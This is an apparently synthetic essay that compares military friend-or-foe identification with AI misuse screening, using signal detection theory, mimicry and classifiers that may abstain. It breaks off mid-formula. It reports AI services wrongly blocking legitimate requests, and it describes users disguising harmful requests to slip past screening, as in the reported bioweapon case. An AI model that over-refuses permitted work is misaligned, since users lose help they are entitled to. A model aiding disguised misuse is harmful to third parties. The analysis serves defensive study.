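# Telling Friend from Foe Under Deception: Combat Identification Failures and AI Misuse Screening

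## The shared problem: sorting friend from foe when someone is pretending

Combat identification means deciding whether something detected in battle is friendly, hostile or neutral. Companies that run AI systems make a similar decision when they screen requests for misuse. Most people who ask for help mean no harm, but a few do, and some of those try to look like everyone else. In both settings, the decider can mistake a harmless party for a hostile one or the reverse, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful.

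On the night of 11 October 1942, in the Battle of Cape Esperance, the American destroyer Duncan left her group and charged a Japanese fleet in the dark. American cruisers saw gun flashes close to ships they knew to be Japanese and fired on the source, very likely the Duncan. She was sinking within ten minutes of leaving her group. The Japanese apparently made the opposite mistake and held their fire because they took her for one of their own, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment after the 1991 Gulf War.

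In AI misuse screening, even a short request can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI conceded that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith work.

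### The military vocabulary

*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), a Canadian defence research report, describes the aim of combat identification as maximising combat effectiveness, which means limiting losses from both enemy and friendly fire. Avoiding friendly fire can't be the only aim, because a force could achieve that by never shooting. Soldiers rely on a general picture of where each side's units are and on any information they can get from the target itself.

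One source of that second kind of information is IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that sends a coded question to a target and recognises a friend by the coded answer. Military writers sometimes use the name more broadly, for any evidence about a particular target. The device can only confirm friends. A target that doesn't answer may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend whose transponder (the box that sends the answer) has failed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought most shooters would hesitate to fire just because a target didn't answer.

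Rules of engagement govern what to do about the silent target. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) reprints the official American definition, which describes them as directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces will start or continue fighting other forces they meet. They matter for identification because they set the default. Under some rules, the shooter must presume an ambiguous target friendly until something proves it hostile, while others require the opposite presumption.

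Fratricide, or friendly fire, means casualties that a force inflicts on its own side or its allies with fire meant for an enemy. Definitions vary in scope. The broadest include anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, except the weapon they are firing themselves. Under these definitions, a faulty shell that falls short onto friendly infantry counts as fratricide, but one that bursts in the gun and kills the man firing it is an accident. The US Army's training command used a much narrower definition, which required the shooter to believe he was firing at the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment excluded only purely mechanical malfunctions, and judged that this choice mattered little because few cases result from equipment failure alone.

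*Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced on 6 December 2026 that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The announcement came two days after another US aircraft wrongly targeted an American F-16, which then went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Parnell objected that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire. In ordinary English, "incorrect targeting" would also include firing on a civilian bus, but Parnell's definition covers only "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". Bryant and Smith borrow the word "neutricide" for attacks on neutrals and civilians.

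### Four outcomes

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such decisions, leaves out most of these distinctions. It classifies each decision by what the case really was and how the decider treated it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | The case is | The decider treats it as | In combat | In AI screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | hostile | hostile | Firing on an enemy | Refusing an attacker |
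| Miss | hostile | benign | Letting an enemy through | Helping an attacker |
| False alarm | benign | hostile | Firing on a friend or a civilian | Refusing a legitimate user |
| Correct rejection | benign | benign | Holding fire on a friend | Helping a legitimate user |

On that October night, the American cruisers made a false alarm and the Japanese made a miss over the same ship. These labels follow the convention that the hostile class is the one being looked for. Some psychologists reverse it. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a study of attachment and paranoia, treats a trustworthy face as the target, so a false alarm there is misplaced trust, which is a miss in the table above.

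A false alarm from an AI service does far less harm than friendly fire. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes one from April 2026. Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a programmer's work, and the service blocked the question as forbidden cyber content. A user can respond to such a block by rephrasing, appealing or going to a competitor. But these errors can be numerous, and they affect the people the service exists to help. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) reported more than 30 complaints that month about blocks on seemingly harmless material, including Russian-language prompts and work in structural biology. Complaints are a poor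 measure of how often these errors occur, since users who had no trouble had no reason to write in.

### Sensitivity, criterion and base rate

Suppose every case has a score for how hostile it looks. An aircraft's score might depend on its heading, its radar emissions and its silence when questioned. A request's score might depend on its wording and the history of the account. Hostile cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups cover overlapping ranges of a single scale, as *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes.

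Sensitivity, which psychologists write d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). When it is zero, the evidence can't distinguish the groups. When it is high, the groups hardly overlap and almost any sensible rule works. The criterion is the score at which the decider starts treating a case as hostile. Lowering it catches more enemies but hits more friends, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, which increases sensitivity, because moving the criterion only trades one error for the other.

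Air defence shows how the harm from each kind of error determines how much evidence is needed before firing. An aircraft carrier is a single, extremely valuable target that even one attacker can cripple, so the US Navy's wartime rule was that an approaching aircraft had to prove itself friendly or at least harmless. The planners who expected to defend NATO's territory in Europe instead presumed an aircraft friendly until there was evidence it was hostile. An intruder that slipped past the first fighters would still meet missiles, more fighters and local guns, so one miss mattered much less. Shooting down a friend was equally bad in both settings, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, so the difference in the harm from a miss was enough to reverse the rule. Tank crews are closer to the carrier's situation, because the tank that fires first has a large advantage and the crew that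 hesitates may die.

Trying to eliminate one kind of error is therefore usually a mistake. The same study warned that very restrictive rules of engagement could raise losses to the enemy by more than they cut losses to friendly fire. Similarly, an AI company that refused every question about computer security would deny help to defenders as well as attackers.

The criterion should also depend on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are hostile. A tank commander in a rear assembly area is surrounded by machines that could kill him, but he never thinks of firing because he knows that practically all of them are friendly. He would be readier to fire at the same silhouette if it came from enemy-held ground. Laboratory subjects in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* made the same kind of adjustment. They set their criterion at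 about 0.2 when targets were frequent and between 0.5 and 0.6 when targets were rare, on a scale where zero means no bias either way. Soldiers sometimes adjust too far. In training exercises, air defence crews who had just come under attack were much readier to judge the next aircraft hostile.

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are hostile, and people tend to underestimate how much. Suppose a screen catches 90 per cent of hostile cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of benign ones. If half of 1,000 cases are hostile, it raises 450 true alarms and 25 false ones. If only one case in 1,000 is hostile, the same screen raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones over 100,000 cases, so about 98 per cent of its alarms are false. A general-purpose AI service is presumably much closer to the second example, though only the companies can estimate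 how close.

A decider can abstain, which means declining to classify a case for now and instead waiting, asking, checking further or passing it to someone else. Verification is a further check that takes extra time or effort and brings evidence the first look did not have. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that in many of the Gulf War's fratricides the shooter was in no imminent danger and could have taken longer to decide. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme for security workers in which individuals show a government photo ID, organisations supply business registration details, and those who pass face fewer blocks. Anthropic still warns them to expect some refusals of permitted work.

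### Noise, concealment and imitation

Friends and enemies get confused for several reasons, and discussions of identification often run them together. The differences matter because the remedies differ.

Noise makes a friend look hostile, or an enemy look friendly, without anyone intending it. On 12 November 1758, two detachments of the British army, one commanded by George Washington, met on a foggy hill at dusk near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania. Each seems to have taken the other for French, and the shooting killed between 13 and 40 men. Shared equipment causes the same confusion in clear weather. In the Gulf War, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, while Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. Helton's blocked question was also a case of noise, since an innocent request happened to resemble a malicious one.

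Noise can make evidence less clear and also change how people act on it. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to shoot at figures they had to tell apart by camouflage pattern. When the experimenters cut the clarity of the patterns to 65 per cent, participants became worse at telling the figures apart and leaned further towards shooting.

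Concealment is an enemy's effort to hide evidence of hostility from the decider. Camouflage, for example, is meant to hide a gun, not to make it look friendly. Bryant and Smith cite a model that divides combat identification into four steps: detecting that something is there, classifying what it is, identifying whose side it is on, and acting. Concealment mainly interferes with the first two. The remedy is to look more closely, with better sensors or from more angles.

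In imitation, a hostile party deliberately displays signals that normally mark a benign one. It works at the third step, so the decider sees the target clearly but draws the wrong conclusion. Examples include an enemy who returns a valid answer to an IFF question, which engineers call spoofing, and a fighter who wears civilian clothes. Bryant and Smith expected hostile groups in irregular wars to mimic civilians. The equivalent in AI is the disguised request, in which a user hides a harmful purpose behind a legitimate-looking one.

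Examining the same signals more closely does not prevent deception by imitation, and may make it worse if the closer look only confirms the disguise. Unlike fog, an enemy can study the rules of engagement, and once he learns which signs earn trust, he has a reason to acquire them. The Office of Technology Assessment raised this concern about devices that recognise enemy weapons by their emissions, asking how reliable they would remain once the enemy knew which characteristics they measured and tried to alter them. Any sign that benign people show and hostile people can easily copy has the same problem.

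Real cases mix the types. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the users had hidden both where they were and what they were working towards. One of them connected through infrastructure in the United States, which concealed the user's real location and supplied a benign one in its place. In biology, a single request can look legitimate while serving a dangerous larger project, so screening requests one at a time may reveal nothing suspicious. In the reverse case, the Duncan benefited from an imitation that nobody on board had attempted.

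### Two reasons an AI system may decline

An AI system can decline a request because it does not know the answer or because the request looks like misuse. The user may find it hard to tell which, since they get no answer either way.

An AI system may decline a request because it is unsure of its own knowledge or because it is unsure of the person asking, and the two decisions rest on different evidence. If someone asks for the opening date of an obscure bridge and the system has no reliable record of it, declining protects the user from a false answer, and the user's motives are irrelevant. When someone asks for the weak points in a piece of software, the system could list them accurately, but declining protects a third party. Under the rules for Daybreak, the later name of its trusted-access programme, OpenAI treats security work with both good and bad uses as abuse when the user has malicious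 intent or lacks proper authorisation, though the text of a request may not reveal either.

As AI models become more capable, they have less need to decline for lack of knowledge, but their help is more useful to attackers, so each missed case of misuse does more harm. Of these two reasons for refusing, lack of knowledge and suspicion of misuse, only the second corresponds to combat identification. A test that counts refusals without separating the reasons could score a model as cautious about misuse when it lacked the knowledge to help.

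### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Mathematical theory can establish where to set the criterion and when abstaining is worthwhile, but the base rate, the sensitivity and the harm from each outcome have to come from elsewhere. Counts of fratricide give some idea of how often one kind of false alarm has happened in war, but they do not yield an error rate, because no army also counts the friends its soldiers correctly spared. Accident inquiries reconstruct minute by minute what the people involved knew and can show which information was missing, but they cover only decisions that went badly.

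The history of wartime disguise is the best source on imitators whose lives were at stake and on how defenders responded, but a disguise that nobody saw through may have left no record. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows the truth about every target and can measure sensitivity and criterion separately. However, the participants know that nobody will die, and the targets on the screen do not usually adapt to them. Tests of AI models also have known answers and can run to thousands of cases, but the hostile requests come from researchers who are guessing what attackers would write. Reports from AI services in use involve real attackers and customers, but the company usually learns the truth only about the cases it investigated. A disguised request that worked stays in its records as ordinary use unless something later reveals it.

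## What imitation does to the best decision rule

A decider facing a doubtful case can estimate the average harm from each verdict. For a benign verdict, it is the probability that the case is hostile times the harm from a miss. For a hostile verdict, it is the probability that the case is benign times the harm from a false alarm. If correct verdicts do no harm, the best rule is to choose the verdict with the lower expected harm each time. Imitation greatly increases the expected harm even under this rule. Resetting the criterion reduces that increase only slightly. A further check reduces it more, but most of the harm then falls on benign parties.

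### The cost-weighted rule

The probability that a case is hostile depends on the base rate and on the evidence. Signal detection theory expresses the evidence as a likelihood ratio: how often hostile cases produce a given score, divided by how often benign cases produce it. If enemy aircraft fail to answer an IFF question five times as often as friendly ones, silence has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying that by the ratio of hostile to benign aircraft in the area gives the odds that this silent aircraft is hostile. The two verdicts cost the same when those odds equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. It follows that the decider should treat a case as hostile when

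likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share benign) / (cost of a miss × share hostile)

The decider can work out the right-hand side before seeing any case. It falls as misses become more harmful or enemies more common, so weaker evidence is enough to treat a case as an enemy.

*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) gives the same rule as a probability threshold. The decider should treat a case as hostile when the probability that it is hostile exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is just under 1 per cent.

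A decider who follows this rule will often make more errors, and should accept that. Hartnett and colleagues tried it on a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They declared 100 of the categories sensitive and set a penalty of 200 points for mistaking a sensitive image for an ordinary one, and 5 for the reverse. When the network chose the label with the lowest expected penalty instead of the most probable label, its accuracy fell from 68.3 to 61.2 per cent, but its average penalty fell from 6.47 to 2.38. They chose the penalties more or less arbitrarily, so the size of the reduction means little. Lynn and Barrett's *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (2014) reports a simulation with the same pattern, in which false alarms were the worse error. The most accurate criterion got 84 per cent of decisions right and earned 7.1 points per decision, while the highest-scoring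 one got 82 per cent right and earned 7.5.

The theory doesn't determine the costs of the errors. In a report on screening airline passengers, CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, calls the acceptable tradeoff between the errors an inherently subjective value judgement and adds that aviation security officials already make it implicitly. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how much evidence scientists should demand before accepting a conclusion, point out that placing the threshold also requires base rates.

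Suppose a decider faces 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hostile, and a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Harm below is measured in false alarms. Scores for hostile and benign cases follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and sensitivity (d′) is 2. The right-hand side of the rule is (1 × 0.99) / (100 × 0.01), or 0.99. The rarity of hostile cases almost exactly cancels the greater harm from missing one, so the best criterion is almost halfway between the two averages. It catches 84 per cent of hostile cases and flags 16 per cent of benign ones. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) uses the same two rates to illustrate a d′ of 2.

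With about 16 misses and 1,583 false alarms, the total loss is about 3,160. Treating everyone as hostile would give a loss of 9,900, and treating everyone as benign would give 10,000, so using the evidence reduces the loss by about two-thirds.

If only 10 of the 10,000 cases are hostile and nothing else changes, the right-hand side rises to about 10. The best criterion then flags fewer than 2 per cent of benign cases and misses 56 per cent of hostile ones. Any stricter rule would do more total harm by the decider's own valuation, though an outsider who saw only the misses might call this one negligent.

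### The rule in military practice

This rule leads to opposite presumptions in carrier and area defence because failing to identify an enemy does far more harm at the carrier. Much weaker evidence therefore justifies firing there.

The choice of presumption also determines which new evidence is most useful. A carrier's defenders already assume that an unknown aircraft is hostile, so a device that recognises enemies adds little, and the Navy concentrated on devices that prove a returning pilot is a friend. Area defenders' pilots start from the assumption that an unknown aircraft may be a friend, so a reliable friend identifier would hardly help them. They need a way to recognise enemies, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that without one they would, in the extreme, never fire at anything.

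For ground troops, the harm from failing to recognize an enemy can change from minute to minute. A Pentagon graph reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment shows how a shooter's sense of danger affects how confident he must be that a target is an enemy before he fires. A shooter who feels safe fires only when he is nearly certain. As his sense of danger grows, he needs less confidence, until at the highest level of danger he holds fire only if he is nearly sure the target is not an enemy.

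The boundary on the graph corresponds to the probability threshold in the formula. If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if sparing an enemy is nine times as bad, it is 10 per cent. The graph is a sketch without measured values. Its horizontal axis is perceived danger, so a crew that wrongly believes it is about to die can apply the rule correctly and still kill friends who posed no threat.

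Danger can also make misidentification more likely, even when targets are easier to recognise. In tank exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, friendly fire became less common as the range shortened, as expected, since closer targets are easier to recognise. But at very short range it became common again. The Office of Technology Assessment's explanation was that tanks fight that close only in a desperate melee, where stress and confusion outweigh the benefit of a clearer view.

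The same study includes a curve of total losses against the strictness of precautions against friendly fire. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise. Their sum falls to a minimum and then rises. The curve is also a sketch, but the example behaves the same way: the total loss is about 10,000 at either extreme of the criterion and 3,160 at the best point between them.

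The best point on that curve depends on the war. In the Gulf, American forces could see and shoot much farther than the Iraqis, so the Office of Technology Assessment thought that more cautious rules might have reduced total casualties, but it also noted that slower battles might have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. Some measures avoid the tradeoff because they lower the whole curve. For example, many of the tanks in that war had no compass, and a crew that knows where it is can avoid straying into friendly fire without anyone shooting at the enemy more slowly.

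### When hostile parties start to imitate

Suppose the 100 hostile parties in the example learn to copy benign signals. The benign scores stay the same, but the hostile scores move towards them until sensitivity falls to 0.5.

A decider who doesn't notice the imitation will keep the old criterion. The number of false alarms stays at 1,583, which gives no sign of a problem, but misses rise from 16 to 69 and the total cost from about 3,160 to about 8,480.

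A decider who notices the imitation can lower the criterion to its new best position. That catches 61 of the 100 hostile parties but flags 41 per cent of benign cases, up from 16 per cent. The total loss is about 7,990, so the adjustment removes only about 500 of the 5,320 that imitation added. It catches about 30 more hostile parties but flags nearly 2,500 more benign ones, or about 83 for each extra catch. That is barely worthwhile when a miss counts as 100 false alarms, and a decider who counted a miss as 50 would not make the adjustment.

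Imitation raises the lowest point of the total-loss curve most of the way to the height of its ends. The choice of how strict to be then matters less than it did, because every setting is bad. Treating everyone as hostile gives a total loss of 9,900, only about a quarter more than the best rule that still uses the evidence.

### Paying for a second look

The decider may have a third option: to abstain and check. In papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise patterns, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when to use this option. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best rule for declining to classify and relates the error rate to the refusal rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the machine's best verdict exceeds the loss from abstaining. The loss from abstaining depends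 on what happens next. *Learning with Rejection*, on how machines can learn when to abstain, mentions further medical tests and the transfer of a phone call to a human employee.

We can add to the example a check that costs 0.3 per case and always reveals whether the case is hostile. If p is the probability that a case is hostile, treating it as benign costs 100p on average, treating it as hostile costs 1 − p, and checking costs 0.3. Checking therefore has the lowest average cost when p is between 0.3 per cent and 70 per cent. This range extends much closer to 0 than to 100 per cent because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, so even a small suspicion justifies a check.

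Before imitation, this rule checks about 35 per cent of benign cases and halves the total cost, to about 1,600. Only one of the 9,900 benign cases is treated as hostile. After imitation, the best rule checks about 98.5 per cent of benign cases and costs about 2,990. Checking all 10,000 cases without looking at the scores would cost 3,000, so the first look is now nearly worthless. Nearly all of the cost comes from checking benign people. They are no longer mistaken for hostile ones, but almost all of them have to prove who they are because of the 100 hostile cases.

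Knowing that imitation is happening is worth much more when a check is available. A decider who keeps using the old thresholds has a loss of about 5,630, against 2,990 for one who adapts. That difference of more than 2,600 is about five times what noticing was worth without a check. The unaware decider goes wrong because the scores no longer correspond to the same probabilities. A case at the lower edge of the old checking range used to have a 0.3 per cent chance of being hostile, and now has a chance of about 1.1 per cent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, though someone still has to find out how the estimates are wrong.

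Real checks are imperfect, and imitators will try to pass them too. Suppose a tenth of hostile parties can pass the check. Under the best rule, the decider still checks nearly everyone, but about ten hostile parties pass and are approved, and the cost rises by about 1,000, to 3,990. If half can pass, the decider does best by checking fewer people and treating 19 per cent of benign cases as hostile without checking them, at a cost of about 7,390. If the decider still believed the check was perfect, the cost would be about 7,970, practically the same as with no check.

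| Situation | Misses | False alarms | Benign cases checked | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before imitation, best criterion, no check | 16 | 1,583 | none | 3,160 |
| After imitation, old criterion, no check | 69 | 1,583 | none | 8,480 |
| After imitation, best criterion, no check | 39 | 4,050 | none | 7,990 |
| Before imitation, best rule with a perfect check | 5 | 1 | 3,430 | 1,600 |
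| After imitation, old rule with a perfect check | 46 | 1 | 3,430 | 5,630 |
| After imitation, best rule with a perfect check | fewer than 1 | 0 | 9,750 | 2,990 |
| After imitation, a tenth of hostile parties can pass the check | 11 | 0 | 9,650 | 3,990 |
| After imitation, half of hostile parties can pass the check | 38 | 1,846 | 5,900 | 7,390 |

Once about 70 per cent of hostile parties can pass, the best rule is to skip the check, because a pass is then too weak as evidence to justify even a price of 0.3. These figures assume that the ability to pass the check is unrelated to looking benign at first sight. A skilled imitator is probably good at both, in which case the check partly repeats the first look and adds less than the table shows.

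An attacker can also try to make every choice look bad. In one attack, Hartnett and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that every available label had a high expected cost under the network's predictions. When the network chose the most probable label, this attack raised its average cost to 13.94, compared with about 8.4 for attacks that pushed it towards a particular wrong label. When it chose by expected cost instead, the average was 3.50. The network had no option to abstain. If it had, this kind of attack would presumably have sent a large number of cases to be checked, which is a serious problem for any defender with a limited number of people to check them.

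### How imitators respond to the rule

So far the number of imitators has stayed fixed, but people choose whether to imitate, and the decision rule affects whether they gain from it. Biologists have studied a version of this problem in Batesian mimicry, in which an edible species (the mimic) comes to resemble a dangerous or foul-tasting one (the model). Many harmless snakes of the American tropics, for example, look like venomous coral snakes.

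A predator does best to attack the mimic and leave the model alone, just as a soldier should fire on the disguised enemy and spare the friend. The mimic therefore corresponds to the enemy, and the model, here the coral snake, corresponds to the friend. Attacking the coral snake is a false alarm, and passing up an edible mimic is a miss.

*Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory* (Oaten, Pearce and Smyth, 1975) made an early connection between the two subjects. Many models of mimicry followed, and *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) reviews them. In these models, the predator attacks anything on one side of a threshold in appearance. The position of the threshold depends on the harm from attacking the species that the mimic resembles, the benefit of eating a mimic, and how common each is. This is the same cost-weighted rule that applies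 to the air-defence officer.

The rule implies that imitation works best when few are doing it. The earlier example illustrates this if we set sensitivity to 0.5, use no check, and change only the number of hostile cases, all of them imitators.

| Hostile cases among 10,000 | Hostile cases treated as benign | Benign cases treated as hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | almost all | almost none |
| 50 | 87% | 5% |
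| 100 | 39% | 41% |
| 200 | 5% | 88% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost all |

The quality of the imitation is the same in every row. With ten imitators, the decider's best policy is to let practically everyone through, because even a perfect check on everyone would add 3,000 in losses to prevent 1,000. With 200 imitators, hardly any succeed, but 88 per cent of benign parties are treated the same way as the imitators.

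The swing is so large because the evidence is weak. Lynn and Barrett emphasise that the best criterion moves further from neutral as sensitivity falls, since the decider must rely more on costs and base rates when cases look alike. With ten hostile cases in 10,000, the best criterion is about 1.2 standard deviations from the midpoint when sensitivity is 2, and 4.6 when it is 0.5. A real decider would adjust more slowly than the table implies, because it has to learn how many imitators there are, and successful ones are hard to count.

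Biologists report the same dependence on numbers. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a 2026 review, explains that mimicry protects less as mimics become more common relative to the species they imitate, so a species can settle into a stable mix of mimics and non-mimics. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* adds that too many mimics reduce a signal's value until natural selection favours predators that discriminate better.

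Birds also seem to check prey by tasting it when its appearance tells them little. In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) put out thousands of mealworms for wild birds in parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. They injected some with bitter quinine and others with water, and fixed both kinds to squares of the same colour, so the birds could tell them apart only by tasting. In both cities, birds tasted and then abandoned the most prey when 40 or 60 per cent were harmless, and fewer when nearly all were bitter or nearly all were edible. Chow's rule implies much the same if tasting has only a small downside and both kinds of error matter.

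Each park had only one mixture, so differences between parks could have affected the results. The peak still appeared in both cities, which have quite different birds. But when He and colleagues counted abandoned prey as a share of prey attacked, only Kyoto had the expected peak. In Nanning the share simply fell as bitter prey became rarer.

How good a disguise has to be depends on what the decider stands to lose or gain. In *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, Sherratt (2002) used signal detection theory to show that a mimic gains little from improving its resemblance beyond a certain point if the species it copies (the model) is harmful to attack, or if mimics are rare or of little value to the predator. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) tested the first of these conditions on people. Volunteers had to tell artificial models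 from mimics, and received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration for attacking a model. As predicted, poorer mimics survived when attacking a model brought a shock.

In military terms, a crude disguise may be enough against a defender who dreads shooting a friend. The disguise needed also depends on whether the defender presumes that unidentified contacts are friendly or hostile. Under area-defence rules, an intruder can stay safe by showing nothing clearly hostile. Near a carrier, it has to give positive proof that it is friendly, such as a valid IFF answer. If it can, it gains more than it would over land, because a single attacker that gets through may disable even a heavily defended carrier.

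Mimics also harm the species they copy. As mimics become more common, predators attack the copied species more often, which is why He and colleagues call such mimics parasitic. Many mathematical models, including that of Oaten, Pearce and Smyth, predict that the copied species will evolve a different appearance. *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics* (Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt, 2009) examines the theory that dangerous animals first became conspicuous to avoid being confused with edible ones.

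Kikuchi and Pfennig doubt that models usually escape their mimics. A mimic that looks more like the model is safer immediately, but local predators haven't learned to avoid the first coral snake with a new pattern. Friendly forces that change their recognition signals face the same difficulty, because a new signal doesn't protect them until those who might fire on them know it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that question-and-answer systems become useful only when virtually every vehicle or aircraft in the area has one.

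The damage to models may be smaller where predators have plenty of other food. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* argues that a well-fed predator does not need to find out which brightly marked prey are edible, so it can leave them all alone. A defender can do the same only if it can accept letting some enemies through. NATO's area defenders could sometimes let a doubtful aircraft pass, but a carrier's defenders could not, so a friendly pilot returning to the ship would bear more of the risk that imitators created.

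## Theorems on classifiers that may abstain

Chow's rule for abstaining works only if the probabilities it uses are right, and imitators make them wrong. Since 2020, computer scientists have worked out what guarantees are possible for a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) that may decline to answer when an adversary picks some of the cases. Under some conditions, such a classifier makes few mistakes and seldom abstains on ordinary cases, however many cases the adversary adds. But most of the proofs assume that the visible evidence always determines the right answer, which rules out a perfect imitation. Many also assign no penalty for abstaining on the adversary's cases.

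### Coverage and selective error

A selective classifier gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains, a designer can either cap the error and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error.

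Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, capped a classifier's error rate by having it abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. Their neural network sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 93.5 per cent right when it answered everything. They set the threshold on about 5,000 labelled photographs and tested it on about 5,000 others. With a cap of 1 per cent, the network answered 78.6 per cent of the new photographs and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong. With a cap of 5 per cent, it answered 96 per cent. They proved that there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the true error exceeds the bound their method computes.

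If the scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the same network could have answered 93.5 per cent of the photographs without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ranking as a benchmark. They trace the shortfall to ambiguous cases, weak models, poor ranking, small samples, and practical imperfections such as a change in the data after training. A common remedy, rescaling the scores to match how often the answers are right, helps little because it seldom changes the ranking.

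Selective error is a poor measure when hostile cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases were hostile, a program that called every case benign would have full coverage and an error of only 1 per cent, but it would miss all 100 hostile cases.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the cases used to set the threshold. Even at the 1 per cent cap, their network gave confident wrong answers to about 36 of the test photographs. These errors are harmless if such photographs turn up rarely, but an adversary who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the network will be wrong every time.

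Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tried this on a program that reads handwritten letters. They found letters that it misread and repeated them many times in the test set. A selective classifier that evaluates each case separately can't detect this, because every copy looks as normal as the original. The same can happen without an adversary. A program trained on lung scans from before 2019 may confidently miss the signs of COVID-19 in scan after scan.

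### Judging a whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues let the classifier abstain, and they gave it the whole batch of unlabeled test cases before it had to choose which to answer. The adversary knows the training data, the trained classifier and the code, and may replace any number of the test cases.

The theorems assume that the correct rule belongs to a known family of rules. The family's VC dimension, d, measures its richness. It is the largest number of cases that rules in the family can label in every possible combination. For example, the family of rules that label a case hostile if it scores above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can label any one case either way, but none of them can label the lower of two cases hostile and the higher one benign.

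Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training cases but disagrees with it on many cases in the batch. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

The proof relies on the correct rule agreeing with the classifier on the training data. If the classifier were wrong about many cases in the batch, the correct rule would be such a rival, and the search could not have stopped. The program therefore detects an error that is repeated across many cases. It rarely abstains on ordinary new cases because they resemble the training cases, on which it never abstains.

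With n training cases and n test cases, both the error on the batch and the abstention rate on ordinary cases are at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Without an adversary, the error would shrink like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general, so halving the bound takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. For d = 10 and a million cases of each kind, their formula gives an error below 7 per cent and an abstention rate below 3.5 per cent on ordinary cases. With 10,000 of each, the error bound is above 50 per cent, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

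No such limit applies to how often the program abstains on the adversary's cases. If the whole batch looks unlike the training data, the program may have to decline everything. The method also works only where cases can be judged in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could review a day's images together and block offensive ones afterwards, but a ship's crew watching one approaching aircraft has no batch to compare it with.

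### Judging one case at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the batch. Cases arrive one by one. Some are ordinary, drawn at random from a fixed source, and the adversary plants the rest. A planted case may be hostile or benign, and the learner (a classifier that improves as it goes) never finds out which cases were planted. It answers or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Its score, which should be as low as possible, is

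mistakes on all cases + abstentions on ordinary cases

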